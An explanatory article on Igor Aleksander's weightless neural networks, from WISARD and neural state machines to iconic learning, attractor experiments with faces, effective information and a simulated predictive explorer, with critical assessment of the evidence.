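# Igor Aleksander's neural state machines and iconic learning

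## Neurons built from memory tables, and machines with internal states

Igor Aleksander, an emeritus professor of neural systems engineering at Imperial College London, spent the first part of his career building electronic circuits that learn to recognise patterns. From about 1990 he argued that related circuits could explain what a mind is. On his account, a mind is a structure made up of all the internal states that a neural network has learned from experience and the transitions between them. He worked out much of the theory with Helen Morton of Brunel University. *The informational mind and the information integration theory of consciousness* summarises their hypothesis that conscious minds are state structures that arise through iconic learning, which trains a network so that its state resembles what its senses deliver.

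Aleksander said he approached the subject as an engineer. Times Higher Education's *Brainy Magnus sees a few of the options* (1997) reports his view that artificial intelligence is of interest only if it tells us something about human intelligence, and that awareness and consciousness are just things the brain does. If so, it makes sense to ask what kind of circuit could do them, and Aleksander already had one kind to work with. His recognisers learned from examples, without hand-written rules, but they responded only to the current picture and kept no internal state from one moment to the next. The theory starts from an attempt to add such a state.

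### From memory circuits to WISARD

*A brief introduction to Weightless Neural Systems* (Aleksander, De Gregorio and colleagues, 2009) traces the method to 1959, when W. W. Bledsoe and I. Browning published a way of reading characters by machine. It cut an image into small groups of dots and looked each group up in a table. In 1966 Aleksander proposed a hardware version, the Stored Logic Adaptive Microcircuit (SLAM), as the building block of a learning network. Memory chips, which came on the market in the late 1970s, allowed him and his colleagues at Brunel to build a large machine called WISARD (Wilkie, Stonham and Aleksander's Recognition Device).

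WISARD took in a picture as a grid of black and white dots. Its wiring divided the dots at random into groups of *n*, and the values of the dots in each group formed the address of one location in a small memory. Every location started at 0. During training, each picture of, say, one person's face wrote a 1 into every location it addressed. WISARD then scored a new picture by counting how many of its memories gave a 1. A set of memories with its counter is a discriminator, and WISARD had one for each class it had to tell apart. It chose the class whose discriminator gave the highest count. Its confidence was the difference between the highest and second-highest counts, divided by the highest, so counts of 180 and 135 gave a confidence of 0.25.

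A new picture could score well without matching any single training picture, because different groups of its dots could match different training pictures. Larger groups made the responses more specific and weakened generalisation.

Sources differ on the machine's dates and on whether it was first. Science Museum Group's *CRS WISARD and key* dates one machine, 1.84 metres high and weighing 302 kilograms, to 1981, and the museum dates a second WISARD computer to 1984. *WISARD* (Aleksander, Thomas and Bowden, 1984) described an industrial product that the firm Computer Recognition Systems had developed under licence, but the 2009 review dates the commercial launch to 1986. Most of these dates would fit a working machine in 1981 and a product some years later.

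Aleksander and colleagues claim only that WISARD was the first neural network machine to be both patented and produced commercially. França, De Gregorio and colleagues repeat the claim in *Advances in Weightless Neural Systems* (2014), but three of the four also wrote the earlier review, so this is hardly independent support. The museum says only that WISARD was among the first applications of a neural network. It was not the first neural machine for recognising patterns, since the museum's collection includes MINERVA, from 1971. WISARD recognised banknotes and voice patterns, and the British police bought systems for faces and fingerprints.

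### A neuron that looks up its answer

The standard artificial neuron multiplies each input by a numerical weight, adds up the results and fires if the total passes a threshold. It learns by adjusting the weights. A weightless neuron uses a table instead. Its *n* inputs, each 0 or 1, form an address, and the neuron outputs the value stored there. With three inputs, the table has 2³ = 8 rows, which can be filled in to compute any of 2⁸ = 256 functions. A single weighted neuron cannot compute some functions that a table can, such as "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A two-input table computes it by storing the four answers.

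A 0 in a row of WISARD's tables could mean either that the correct output was 0 or that no input had selected that row yet. This ambiguity was a problem for more ambitious uses, so Aleksander's later neurons had a third value, *u*, for undefined. A neuron that reaches a *u* outputs 0 or 1 at random, with equal probability.

*Phenomenal Weightless Machines* (Aleksander and Morton, 2009) sets out the rules for the version the theory relies on. Every row starts at *u*. During training, an extra input line carries the desired output, and the neuron stores that bit in the row for the current input pattern. If a later example has the opposite output for the same pattern, the row goes back to *u*. When an unfamiliar pattern arrives, the neuron gives the output stored for the nearest pattern by Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings of bits differ.

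Suppose a three-input neuron has been trained on three examples: 000 with output 0, 110 with output 1, and 111 with output 1. Comparing the other five input patterns with these examples determines the output for three of them.

| Input | Nearest stored pattern | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | itself | 0 |
| 110 | itself | 1 |
| 111 | itself | 1 |
| 001 | 000 | 0 |
| 011 | 111 | 1 |
| 101 | 111 | 1 |
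| 010 | 000 and 110, which disagree | random |
| 100 | 000 and 110, which disagree | random |

Now let a fourth example pair 111 with 0. The row for 111 goes back to *u*, and the loss spreads. The patterns 011 and 101 had taken their answer from 111. Each now lies two bits from both surviving examples, which disagree, so these outputs become random as well. (The papers are not quite uniform about 111 itself. Aleksander and Gamez (2009), in *Iconic Training and Effective Information*, delete a contradicted entry. If deletion makes the pattern count as unfamiliar, its neighbour 110 would supply a 1.)

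An earlier design, the generalising RAM or G-RAM, worked out the answers for unfamiliar patterns straight after training and wrote them into the empty rows. This is impractical for a neuron with many inputs. The neurons in Aleksander and Morton's 2009 example have 288 inputs, so a full table would need 2²⁸⁸ rows, roughly 5 × 10⁸⁶. The neurons in *Learning State Prediction Using a Weightless Neural Explorer* (Aleksander and Morton, 2014) store only the training examples and compare each input with them when it arrives. The experimenter can also set a maximum distance from the stored examples, beyond which the neuron answers at random.

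Weightless networks are now a small field, of interest mainly because their hardware is cheap and uses little power. In *TsetlinWiSARD*, Duan, Sartori and colleagues (2026) still count WISARD among the most studied designs and propose a fix for its tendency to fill its memory with 1s until the discriminators tie. In *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, Eren, Ezquerro and Özdenizci (2026) write that researchers have tried the recent gradient-trained versions almost exclusively on small image-classification tasks, and that their own system is the first to apply weightless networks to abstract visual puzzles.

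### Machines with an inner state

Aleksander and Morton (2019), in *Systems with 'subjective feelings'*, divide machines into those with inner states and those without. A doorbell has none because its action depends only on the current input. A pendulum has one, since the effect of a push depends on where the pendulum is in its swing. Although WISARD has memory, it has no inner state in this sense, because once training stops it always gives the same response to the same picture, whatever came before.

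The simplest mathematical description of a machine with inner states is the finite-state machine, or automaton. Time runs in steps. At each step *t* the machine is in a state *s(t)* and receives an input *i(t)*, and two functions describe everything it does:

$$s(t+1) = f(s(t), i(t))$$

$$o(t) = g(s(t))$$

The first function gives the next state, and the second gives the output. A coin-operated turnstile, for example, has two states, locked and unlocked, and two inputs, a coin and a push. A coin unlocks the turnstile, and a second coin changes nothing. A push locks it again if it is unlocked and otherwise leaves it locked. The output function is trivial, since the bar gives way only when the turnstile is unlocked. The result of a push therefore depends on earlier inputs, which the state records.

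An engineer normally writes the function *f* in advance, but Aleksander let neurons learn it. In the 2014 paper's definition, a neural state machine is a finite-state machine in which every state variable is the output of a weightless neuron. The outputs feed back as inputs, so at each step a neuron looks up an address made partly of outside signals and partly of the machine's current state. With *k* neurons, the state has *k* bits, and *f* is the contents of the *k* tables.

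One neuron is enough for the turnstile. Its three inputs are a coin bit, a push bit and the current state, where 1 means unlocked. Four training examples cover every coin and every push: 100 and 101 give 1, while 010 and 011 give 0. When nobody touches the turnstile, the input is 000 or 001. Each of these is one bit away from an example with output 1 and one bit away from an example with output 0, so the lock's next state is random. Two more examples, 000 giving 0 and 001 giving 1, fix this by making each state lead back to itself when there is no coin or push. Aleksander calls such states re-entrant. A neural state machine has to learn them through training, because its wiring alone does not provide them.

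### The general neural unit and MAGNUS

The general neural unit is a single-layer version of this arrangement, large enough to be useful. Its neurons are G-RAMs, and their outputs serve as both the unit's output and its state, so it needs no separate output function. Each neuron takes some inputs from the external pattern and some from the layer's previous output, and the designer picks both sets at random. In *General neural unit*, Aleksander and Morton (1991) showed that the unit could retrieve learned images from distorted versions. They also predicted how much feedback would give the best retrieval, and their experiments confirmed the prediction.

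The 2009 example has a layer of 144 by 144 neurons, 20,736 in all, and an input picture of the same size. Each neuron takes 144 of its inputs from the picture and 144 from the state, so it samples only one bit in 144 of each.

MAGNUS (1994), short for Multi-Automata of General Neural Units, let users connect these units in any arrangement to model structures in the brain. *From WISARD to MAGNUS* describes it as a state machine that stores sensory experience in its state structure. By 1997, according to Times Higher Education, it had about a million neurons with about 100 inputs each, compared with perhaps 6,000 to 7,000 for a neuron in the human brain. Aleksander reported that MAGNUS always chose drink over food when thirsty, but chose unpredictably when neither thirsty nor hungry. He saw in this the beginnings of something like free will. The unpredictable choices could also come from the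 neurons' design, since they output at random whenever their training examples don't determine an answer.

Barry Dunmall of Imperial College turned MAGNUS into a commercial program for Windows, the Neural Representation Modeller (NRM). Aleksander and his colleagues ran many of their later experiments on it.

The phrase "neural state machine" has since acquired a second meaning. Hudson and Manning's *Learning by Abstraction* (2019) uses it for a system that answers questions about images. The system turns an image into a graph, with objects as the nodes and relations such as "holding" or "behind" as the links. It then translates the question into a series of instructions and shifts its attention from node to node until it reaches an answer. The paper cites Aleksander's "The consciousness of a neural state machine" (1994), but the two systems have little in common. Aleksander's states are patterns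 of activity across a whole network and accumulate as it learns, whereas Hudson and Manning's are the objects in a single image, and the system builds a new set for each image.

### Why states, and why tables

Aleksander objected to symbolic AI, in which a programmer writes rules for manipulating symbols. In *Reverse Engineering the Mind*, he wrote that the programmer of an autonomous machine has to foresee too many contingencies. A neural state machine's transitions between states come instead from what has happened to it.

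His other complaint was that the symbols need not describe what they stand for. His example was IDA, a program by Stan Franklin of Memphis University that assigned sailors to new postings by email. IDA might represent Florida by the letters "FL". It could recommend Florida, but it had no state that described what being there is like, unless someone programmed that in separately.

Aleksander had a different objection to weighted networks. The 2019 paper says that a weightless description removes the idea that cognition and consciousness are hidden in the values of the weights. The state is what matters, and one can often look at it directly. Aleksander and Gamez trained layers of 98 by 98 neurons on pictures of famous faces, with one neuron for each dot, and followed the network from state to state by eye.

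These arguments vary in strength. The one about contingencies counts only against hand-written rules, not against networks that learn from data. Inspecting the network by eye depends on training it with pictures, and a weighted network with feedback would show the same faces if trained the same way. Pentti Haikonen, another researcher on machine consciousness, worked with conventional weighted neurons. Aleksander's theory of the mind does not need the tables, though they have practical merits, since a single presentation is enough to store a transition and anyone can read what a neuron has stored.

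The complaint about "FL" also applies to Aleksander's own machine as described so far. The definition of a neural state machine allows a trainer to assign Florida an arbitrary string of 0s and 1s, which would be no more like Florida than the two letters are.

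## How iconic learning makes an internal state resemble its input

With iconic learning, the trainer can no longer choose that string. While the machine learns about Florida, the pattern from its senses also sets the outputs that its neurons must store. Its state for Florida therefore consists of bits copied from what it sensed there. Aleksander had devoted a paper to the method by 1996, *Iconic Learning in Networks of Logical Neurons*, and his later work with Morton and with David Gamez is based on the method.

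### The teaching line

Each neuron has a teaching line, an extra input that carries its desired output. In iconic learning, this line comes from a point in the input pattern, whereas in an ordinary recogniser a person or a program sets its value.

Aleksander and Morton described in 2009 how this works for *k* neurons connected to a pattern P. Each neuron takes *n* inputs from random points of P, plus a teaching line from one point of P. After a training step, when P appears again with the teaching lines off, the *k* outputs reproduce *k* points of P, so the output pattern Q is now a sampling of P.

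A neuron's ordinary inputs don't have to include the dot that its teaching line copies. For example, the teaching line might come from a dot on Einstein's moustache, and the inputs from dots scattered over the rest of the picture. After training, the neuron outputs the moustache dot's value whenever those other dots have the values they had in training. The network can later repair a damaged picture because its neurons fill in parts of it from other parts.

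If each neuron takes some of its inputs from Q and the rest from P, Q becomes the state of a neural state machine. Aleksander and Morton call this a phenomenal state, meaning one that represents the sensed world directly, because P alone determines it. That is true of the state the machine learns, but once the machine is running, its state also depends on its previous state.

There can be fewer neurons than dots, which Aleksander and colleagues call a many-to-some mapping. Two pictures that differ only in dots that no teaching line samples will then produce the same state. In their 2014 paper, Aleksander and Morton assume that the state has the same dimensions as the input, with one neuron for each dot.

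Their 2019 tutorial turns the idea into a condition on the next state. In the notation used earlier, Aleksander and Morton require that

$$s(t+1) = f(s(t), i(t)) \simeq i(t)$$

where ≃ means "is equal to or uniquely similar to". The state may differ from the input, as long as it still picks out that input and no other. They give no measure of similarity, which causes trouble later.

### From a copy to an attractor

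The trainer adds a second step to make the copy last. The picture is now in the state, so the feedback lines also carry it to the neurons, and the same picture again supplies the desired outputs. Each neuron stores its part of the transition from this state to itself, which makes the state re-entrant. In the 2014 version, the trainer repeats this step with different external inputs, often random noise, so that the state does not depend on any one of them.

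A re-entrant state becomes an attractor if similar states move towards it. This can happen when each neuron gives the output stored for the training example nearest to its current input. Suppose a network has four neurons and no external input, each neuron receives all four bits of the state, and the network is trained on 1111 and 0000. Every neuron then stores an output of 1 for 1111 and 0 for 0000. If the network starts in state 1110, which is one bit away from 1111 and three bits away from 0000, all four neurons output 1. The network reaches 1111 in one step and stays there.

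Any other state with three 1s does the same, and any state with a single 1 changes to 0000. The six states with two 1s are equally far from both patterns. In these states, every neuron outputs at random, and the network moves randomly among them until it reaches a state with more of one digit than the other.

Partial wiring can prevent a network from holding the patterns it was trained on. For example, a network might be trained on 1110 and 1101, with the neuron for the third bit receiving only the first two bits. That neuron receives 11 for both patterns but must output 1 for the first and 0 for the second, so it outputs 0 or 1 at random and neither pattern is stable. Connecting it to the last two bits instead would solve the problem, since it would then receive 10 for 1110 and 01 for 1101.

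More connections make such clashes rarer. If two pictures differ in 30% of their dots, a neuron with *n* randomly chosen inputs receives identical bits from both with probability 0.7ⁿ, which is about 12% for 6 inputs and about 1 in 90,000 for 32.

### Four faces in 9,604 neurons

Aleksander and Gamez tested how many connections the method needs. They trained their layer of 98 by 98 neurons on pictures of Einstein, Mandela, Obama and Sarkozy. In the first experiments, the layer had no external input. For each picture, they set both the layer's current output and its desired output to that face. Then they started the layer in states it had not learned and observed which states followed.

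With 32 random connections per neuron, the layer consistently settled into one of the four faces. In the illustrated run, it went from a random state to a face in four steps. With 6 connections, the Obama and Sarkozy faces were preserved reasonably well, but the Einstein and Mandela faces merged into a single stable state.

Aleksander and Gamez blame contradicted neurons, which must give opposite outputs for the same input. The Einstein and Mandela pictures both have large white areas, so they resemble each other more than the other pairs do. Aleksander and Gamez did not calculate the number of contradictions, but the 30% figure allows a rough estimate. About 2,880 neurons would have to give opposite outputs for the two faces. With 6 connections per neuron, about 340 of these would receive the same input from both faces, while with 32 there would probably be none. The limit reappeared in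 Aleksander and Morton's 2014 machine, which had only 81 neurons in its learning layer. They could reduce the inputs per neuron from 81 to 10, though learning was slower and there was some noise, but at 5 the system collapsed.

Random wiring can link parts of the layer indirectly when the direct connections are cut. Aleksander and Gamez removed all direct connections between the top left and top right quarters of the layer. With 30 connections per neuron, a fragment of Obama's face in an otherwise random state still grew into the whole face, although the top right quarter filled in late. With 8 connections it did not, but they expected a network that sparse to fail even without the cut. They also noticed that Einstein's and Mandela's faces no longer fused, and attributed this to a luckier set of random connections. The networks in this test also had more connections than the one that fused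 the faces, so luck may not be the whole explanation.

With local wiring, each neuron received 25 inputs, all from the 5-by-5 square around it. The four faces were still stable, and the layer recovered a face after the experimenters had set 70% of its dots arbitrarily. About half of those dots would be right by chance, so about 65% of the picture was still correct. From completely random starts, however, the layer settled into patchworks of several faces, which Aleksander and Gamez call "nightmarish". In 30 such tests, no final state appeared twice.

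The patchworks form because neighbouring neurons share most of their inputs, so they tend to respond alike. A small region drifts towards whichever face it happens to resemble, then grows until it meets a region that has drifted towards a different one. The layer has no long-range connections to bring the two regions to the same face. Larger squares, of 9, 13 and 19 dots a side, produced less fragmentation. To see the boundaries more clearly, the experimenters also trained layers on only two pictures, one all black and one all white. With squares of 25 dots a side, one of these layers took 22 steps to settle from noise and still had a boundary.

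### How much information a settled state carries

The experiments had a second purpose, which was to measure effective information. This quantity comes from David Balduzzi and Giulio Tononi, who developed it as part of a theory of consciousness. It measures how much a system's current state narrows down the states it could have come from:

$$ei = H(\text{before}) - H(\text{after})$$

Here *H* is entropy, the uncertainty in bits. "Before" is the entropy when every earlier state is equally likely, and "after" is the entropy given the current state. Balduzzi and Tononi look back only to the immediate cause, whereas Aleksander and Gamez look back from the final stable state to the state in which the run began.

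With 9,604 neurons there are 2⁹⁶⁰⁴ possible starting states, so the uncertainty about the starting state is 9,604 bits before the final state is known. Suppose a quarter of the starting states lead to each face. Finding the layer in the Obama state then leaves 2⁹⁶⁰² candidates, or 9,602 bits of uncertainty, so the effective information is 9,604 − 9,602 = 2 bits. In general, if the starting states are divided equally among *t* final states, each final state carries log₂ *t* bits. In the network with 6 connections, the starting states for both Einstein and Mandela lead to a single fused state. These make up half of all starting states, so the fused state carries log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

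The equal shares are an assumption, since Aleksander and Gamez did not count how often random starts reached each face. A face that attracted only a tenth of the starting states would carry log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. The formula also assumes that a given start always leads to the same face, but neurons that break ties at random may send it to different ones. In the four-neuron network, five states always lead to 1111, five always lead to 0000, and the remaining six can end in either. If the layer ends in 1111, each of the five states that always lead there has probability 1/8 of being the start, and each of the six that can end in either has probability 1/16. The remaining uncertainty is 3.375 bits out of 4, so the effective information is 0.625 bits, whereas the formula would give 1.

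For the locally wired network, Aleksander and Gamez could only say that the mixed states carried more than 2 bits, because they had no easy way to count the stable states. Their 30 tests produced no repeats, which allows a rough estimate. If there were only 150 equally likely final states, 30 tests would avoid a repeat less than 5% of the time. So there are probably more than 150, which puts the average above 7 bits if each starting state always leads to the same final state.

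The network that produced meaningless patchworks scored higher on integration than the one that reliably recovered faces. A patchwork preserves more detail about the random state the run started from, but that detail has nothing to do with the faces. Aleksander and Gamez warn that only some states carried information about the experienced world, and that anyone using integration to measure consciousness should take care.

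### Letting the world back in

A layer without external input can hold faces, but it cannot respond to a new one, so for their last experiments Aleksander and Gamez added a second layer of 98 by 98 neurons to serve as a retina. Each neuron in the main layer now had 34 inputs. Sixteen came from random neurons in its own layer, as feedback. Two carried the same bit, which represented the dot at the corresponding place on the retina. The other sixteen all carried one control bit shared by the whole network.

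A bit repeated on sixteen lines counts sixteen times towards the Hamming distance, so repetition plays the role of a numerical weight in a conventional neuron.

In the first stage of training, with the control bit at 0, the network learned to output all white for an all-white input and all black for an all-black input, which was enough to make it copy whatever was on the retina. In the second stage, the experimenters put the main layer in a random state, showed a face on the retina and switched the control bit to 1. They trained the network once to move from the random state to the face and once to stay there. Repeating this from several random states made it easier for the network to move from one face to another later.

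In one test, the main layer began in the Einstein state with Obama's face on the retina, and by the sixth step it showed Obama. The table rule may explain why this took several steps. At first, only two of a neuron's inputs can change, while its sixteen feedback lines still carry the Einstein state. Its nearest stored example switches to Obama only if those sixteen lines carry nearly the same values for both faces. The first neurons to change then alter the feedback other neurons receive, and the change spreads. In a second test, the main layer started in a random state with part of Sarkozy's face on the retina, and it completed the face by the sixth step.

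The feedback that helps the network complete a face also makes it resist switching to a new one. Aleksander and Gamez tried several connection patterns and training times to find a balance between states that ignored new input and states that responded to it, and they report these results as a reasonable outcome. They chose the balance by hand, and the iconic rule does not determine it.

They again calculate the effective information as 2 bits, this time by assuming that a quarter of all retinal pictures lead to each face, whatever state the main layer is in. This assumption leaves out the influence of the previous state, which the experiment was meant to study.

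The trade-off also affects whether a network meets the condition from 2019. A network with strong attractors will turn an unfamiliar face into one of the four it was trained on. The resulting state is at best similar to the input, and not uniquely so, because many different pictures lead to it. Weaker attractors would keep the state closer to the input but repair less. Repair is not unique to iconic tables. Murray Shanahan (2006), who built a robot controller with the same software, notes that these neurons form attractor networks with properties similar to those of Hopfield nets, a classic weighted design.

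### What "iconic" requires

Aleksander and colleagues chose the word "iconic" because the internal states mirror the patterns of input events. In the face experiments, the likeness is visible on a screen. Gamez summarises the theory in *The informational mind and the information integration theory of consciousness* and writes that iconic learning only requires the data to map onto the neurons in some "arbitrary but consistent way", so the result need not be a neat picture. He contrasts this with representations in which a single neuron stands for a whole object.

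For the randomly wired layer he is clearly right. Shuffling the neurons' positions on the screen, while keeping every wire attached, turns the image of Obama into speckle. Yet every transition stays the same, the network repairs the same damage and its effective information does not change. The visible face helps only the experimenter, who can see at a glance that two memories have fused. With local wiring, the layout does affect behaviour, since it determines which neurons connect. Layout can also help an investigator measure activity. Shanahan used computer vision techniques to compare activity in different parts of his model, which made sense because all of those parts shared the layout of the camera image.

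However, "arbitrary but consistent" can mean two things. A mapping can be consistent dot by dot, with each neuron always copying the same dot, or picture by picture, with each whole picture always receiving the same string. Only the dot-by-dot kind ensures that similar pictures receive similar strings. The picture-by-picture kind would also allow an arbitrary label, such as "FL" for Florida.

*Learned Categorical Perception in Neural Nets* describes two ways to code eight lines of increasing length. A "place" code puts a single 1 at the position for that length, while a "thermometer" code fills in 1s up to that position. The researchers regarded the thermometer code as more iconic because it preserves some of the structure of the lengths.

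| Line length | Place code | Thermometer code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10000000 | 10000000 |
| 2 | 01000000 | 11000000 |
| 8 | 00000001 | 11111111 |

The thermometer code and the place code are both consistent and unique, but they affect generalisation differently. Suppose a weightless neuron has learned to output 0 for length 1 and 1 for length 8, and then receives length 2. In the thermometer code, length 2 is one bit from length 1 and six bits from length 8, so the neuron outputs 0. In the place code, it is two bits from each, so the neuron outputs 0 or 1 at random. Resemblance between codes therefore affects the neuron's output, whether or not anyone can see a picture in them. This resemblance has to come from the senses, because iconic learning does not create it. A network that faithfully copied place-coded lines would have the same problem with length 2.

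Aleksander had set a stricter requirement in his tutorial slides, *Models Consciousness* (Aleksander, 2004). Each of the smallest events in the world should have a unique code, and the codes should combine in the mechanism as the events combine in the world. A shuffled face meets this requirement because the code for the face still contains the codes for its dots, but "FL" doesn't because no part of it stands for a beach or a palm tree.

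In iconic learning, the teaching lines fix which neuron copies which dot before training starts, so the decoding is a physical fact about the machine and its history rather than an observer's choice. An observer free to choose any decoding could find Obama in almost any set of bits. Similarly, Gamez argues in *Information Theories of Consciousness* (2018) that one can extract any given pattern of information from both a conscious and an unconscious brain.

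It is harder to say how iconic a given state is. In a review of the theory, Gamez calls for a mathematical measure, perhaps based on graph theory or category theory, because an experimenter's judgement cannot test the hypothesis systematically. One could start by checking whether inputs that differ in many bits produce states that differ in many bits. The face network would do well on this test while it was copying its retina but badly once it had settled, because two quite different fragments of Sarkozy's face can lead to exactly the same state.

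## How stored states serve as memory, imagination and prediction

A state that copies something becomes useful when it can persist after that thing is gone or lead to another state. Aleksander tried to derive memory, imagination, planning and the understanding of words from these two properties. Aleksander and Morton set out the argument as state diagrams in a 2019 tutorial. The tutorial describes a machine but does not simulate one, so the evidence has to come from earlier work, mainly a model of a tool-making crow and a small simulated explorer.

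### Memory and the neutral input

In the diagrams, Aleksander and Morton use φ, the neutral input, to represent perceiving nothing in particular. It creates no state of its own. When a robot sees a hall, for example, it moves from whatever state it was in to its hall state, a copy of the sight. If φ arrives while the robot is still in that state, the neurons learn to maintain it. The hall state then persists when the hall is out of view, as a memory of the last thing seen. The same φ can do this for every state the robot learns.

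If the robot sees a kitchen next, it also learns a transition from one state to the other. The whole diagram then has four entries:

| Current state | Input | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| any earlier state | sight of the hall | hall |
| hall | sight of the hall, or φ | hall |
| hall | sight of the kitchen | kitchen |
| kitchen | sight of the kitchen, or φ | kitchen |

### Wandering between states

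Experience usually gives a state several successors. Say the robot has gone from the hall to the kitchen and back on one day, and from the hall to the garden and back on another. Aleksander and Morton assert that under φ the machine can now stay where it is or move to any of the learned successors, each with some probability. They call this exploration of past experience thought. With invented probabilities, the robot's diagram might look like this:

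| Current state | Next: hall | Next: kitchen | Next: garden |
|---|---|---|---|
| hall | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| kitchen | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| garden | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

One run under φ could go hall, hall, garden, hall, kitchen, with a probability of 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/4, or 1 in 64. The robot has never gone from the garden to the kitchen in a single trip, but this run joins the two halves of that route, garden to hall and hall to kitchen. A run could never go straight from the garden to the kitchen, because the robot has not learned that transition.

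In this account φ has two conflicting jobs. It must hold the machine in its current state to serve as memory, but allow it to move to other states to serve as thought. If φ is a fixed pattern and the neurons have stored "hall plus φ gives hall", the input to every neuron exactly matches what it has stored, so the robot stays in the hall state permanently.

Wandering is possible if φ varies, as random noise does. A neuron in the hall state then responds according to the examples it stored with the hall in view or those it stored with the kitchen in view, depending on which are closer to the noise. Each neuron responds separately, and the closer examples will differ between neurons, so the next state will be a mixture of hall and kitchen dots. The feedback would still have to turn this mixture into one picture or the other. Aleksander and Morton say only that the probabilities depend on "technological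 and learning exposure detail", and that the claim can be shown to hold in specific cases.

### Imagination with the eyes closed

Aleksander (2009) explains in *Designing Conscious Systems* why a sequence of states can run without the input it was learned from. A neuron's feedback inputs may be enough to select the right stored example, even when its other inputs have values that did not occur in training.

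This effect can be strong in the wiring he describes for the crow model, where each neuron has 144 inputs from the state and 144 from the scene. If two stored examples differ in 30% of their dots, in both the state and the scene, and the current state matches one of them exactly, the other is about 43 bits further away on the state side. An unfamiliar scene can offset that difference only if it matches the wrong example on practically every scene dot where the two examples differ.

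Aleksander says that imagined fiction comes either from random state transitions or from language. As an example of the latter, he says that someone who has never seen an igloo can picture one when told that it is made of ice bricks.

In *Reverse Engineering the Mind*, Aleksander argues that imagined scenes seem fainter than real ones because a network with feedback recalls its states less accurately as it learns more of them. This fits the face experiments, in which a well-connected layer that had learned only four faces settled reliably into one of them.

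The same article illustrates a simulation of vision. When the model's "eyes" are closed, its imagination module is the most active and produces an arbitrary face. When they are open, perception takes over and the model recognises the face in front of it. The system also reports whether it is seeing or imagining, based on where most of the activity is.

### Betty the crow

In their 2009 model, Aleksander and Morton applied these ideas to Betty, a crow that zoologists at Oxford University had studied for its ability to make tools. They trained the network on a sequence of pictures in which a crow makes a tool and uses it to lift a food canister out of a jar.

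After training, a picture of the canister in the jar, with a bendable rod nearby, triggered a matching sequence of internal states, which Aleksander and Morton interpret as imagining a future action. Once the crow had taken the food, a picture of the empty jar triggered a different sequence that stood for doing nothing. They call the behaviour only "quasi-phenomenal" because the pictures show the crow from outside.

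The model shows that a scene can trigger a learned sequence and that a changed scene can trigger another, but it is weak evidence of planning. The training pictures contained the solution, so the network did not discover that bending the rod would help. The caption in Aleksander's paper describes the sequence as recalling a previous successful trial. The sequence counts as a plan only because it runs before the action, and the model has no output that would carry out the action.

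Neither paper reports how often the right sequence appeared, or what happened with a jar or rod that looked different. The caption gives 72 inputs of each kind, whereas the text gives 144. The caption also gives 2,076 neurons instead of 20,736, probably because a digit was left out.

### An explorer that predicts its next position

Prediction is harder than recall for iconic learning, because a state that copies the world as it is now will match the world's next state only if nothing changes. In 2014, Aleksander and Morton solved this by giving the network its own action as an input, so that it could learn what the world would look like after that action. They compare this input to proprioception, the body's sense of its own movements.

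The simulated world was a grid of 9 by 9 dots. A black square of 3 by 3 dots marked the explorer's position, and it could be in nine places that did not overlap. The edges wrapped around, so moving up from the top right corner led to the bottom right. A unit of three neurons chose actions at random. It moved the explorer up, down, left or right with probability 1/8 each, and left it standing still with probability 1/2. A layer of 81 neurons, one for each dot, made the predictions. (The paper's letters for these modules are inconsistent.)

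Each step had four parts. The action unit picked an action, and the layer produced its guess at the next picture. The world then changed, and iconic training corrected the guess by storing the picture that had actually followed. The scores over ten runs of ten steps were:

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 3 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 9 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

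The layer learned to produce valid pictures before it learned to predict correctly. Seven of its first ten guesses showed a proper black square in one of the nine positions, as did all its guesses in later runs.

A machine that always predicted "no move" would be right about half the time, so the first four runs give little evidence of learning. The last four do show learning, because such a machine would almost never score 40 out of 40.

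The layer had to learn 45 pairs, made up of nine positions and five actions, so a table of 45 answers would be a complete solution. The neurons usually respond to an unfamiliar input as they would to the nearest stored example, which doesn't help here. The example nearest to a new pair will normally match only its position or only its action, and so predict the wrong square. The layer therefore has to be trained on a pair before it can predict the result reliably.

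The perfect scores therefore came surprisingly early. By the end of the sixth run, the explorer had taken 60 steps, about 30 of which would have been moves. Thirty random moves would cover only about 20 of the 36 pairs that involve a move. By a rough estimate, a machine that could predict only pairs it had already encountered would average about 3 correct predictions in the first run and 7 or 8 in the seventh. Four perfect runs in a row, starting with the seventh, would take a lot of luck. Aleksander and Morton call the result typical but give no statistics over repeated trials. The random actions may also have been less evenly spread than the stated probabilities suggest.

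They then repeated the experiment with fewer internal connections. Confidence here means 100% minus the average percentage of noise in the predicted pictures.

| Inputs per neuron | Runs needed | Confidence | Memory reported (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | 7 | 100% | 464,940 |
| 40 | 17 | 100% | 564,570 |
| 20 | 25 | 99.53% | 405,000 |
| 10 | 37 | 94.32% | 329,670 |

The system collapsed with 5 inputs per neuron. With 10, the noise amounted to four or five wrong dots in a picture of 81. The 370 training steps in that version would have taken the explorer through nearly all 45 pairs, so its success is easier to explain than the fully connected layer's.

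Cutting each neuron's inputs from 81 to 40 increased the memory needed, because each neuron stored shorter examples but many more of them. Three of the four memory figures equal 81 neurons × the number of training steps × one more than the number of inputs. For 20 inputs, the same calculation gives 425,250, so the printed figure looks like an error.

The explorer predicts only one step ahead and never uses its predictions to choose actions. Its actions are always random, and the paper leaves action selection to "current work".

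### Wanting something

To choose an action, the machine needs a way to represent a goal. In the 2019 account, it first learns which action goes with each state, by exploring at random or by being driven around. A path through its states then corresponds to a path through the world. If an input or an internal state represents a goal, that goal can become an attractor, and Aleksander and Morton suggest that the path towards it gives the actions needed to reach it. They extend the idea to playing the piano and planning an escape from jail.

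For the robot in the garden, hunger might make the kitchen state the attractor. The path would go through the hall, and the robot could work out its moves from the states along the way. But states moving towards an attractor become more and more similar to it, and places along a route need not, since a hall may look less like a kitchen than the garden does. The network would have to learn separately that, when the robot is hungry, the garden state leads to the hall state and the hall state leads to the kitchen state. Random exploration while hungry would also teach it to go from the hall to the garden, so something has to select the useful transitions.

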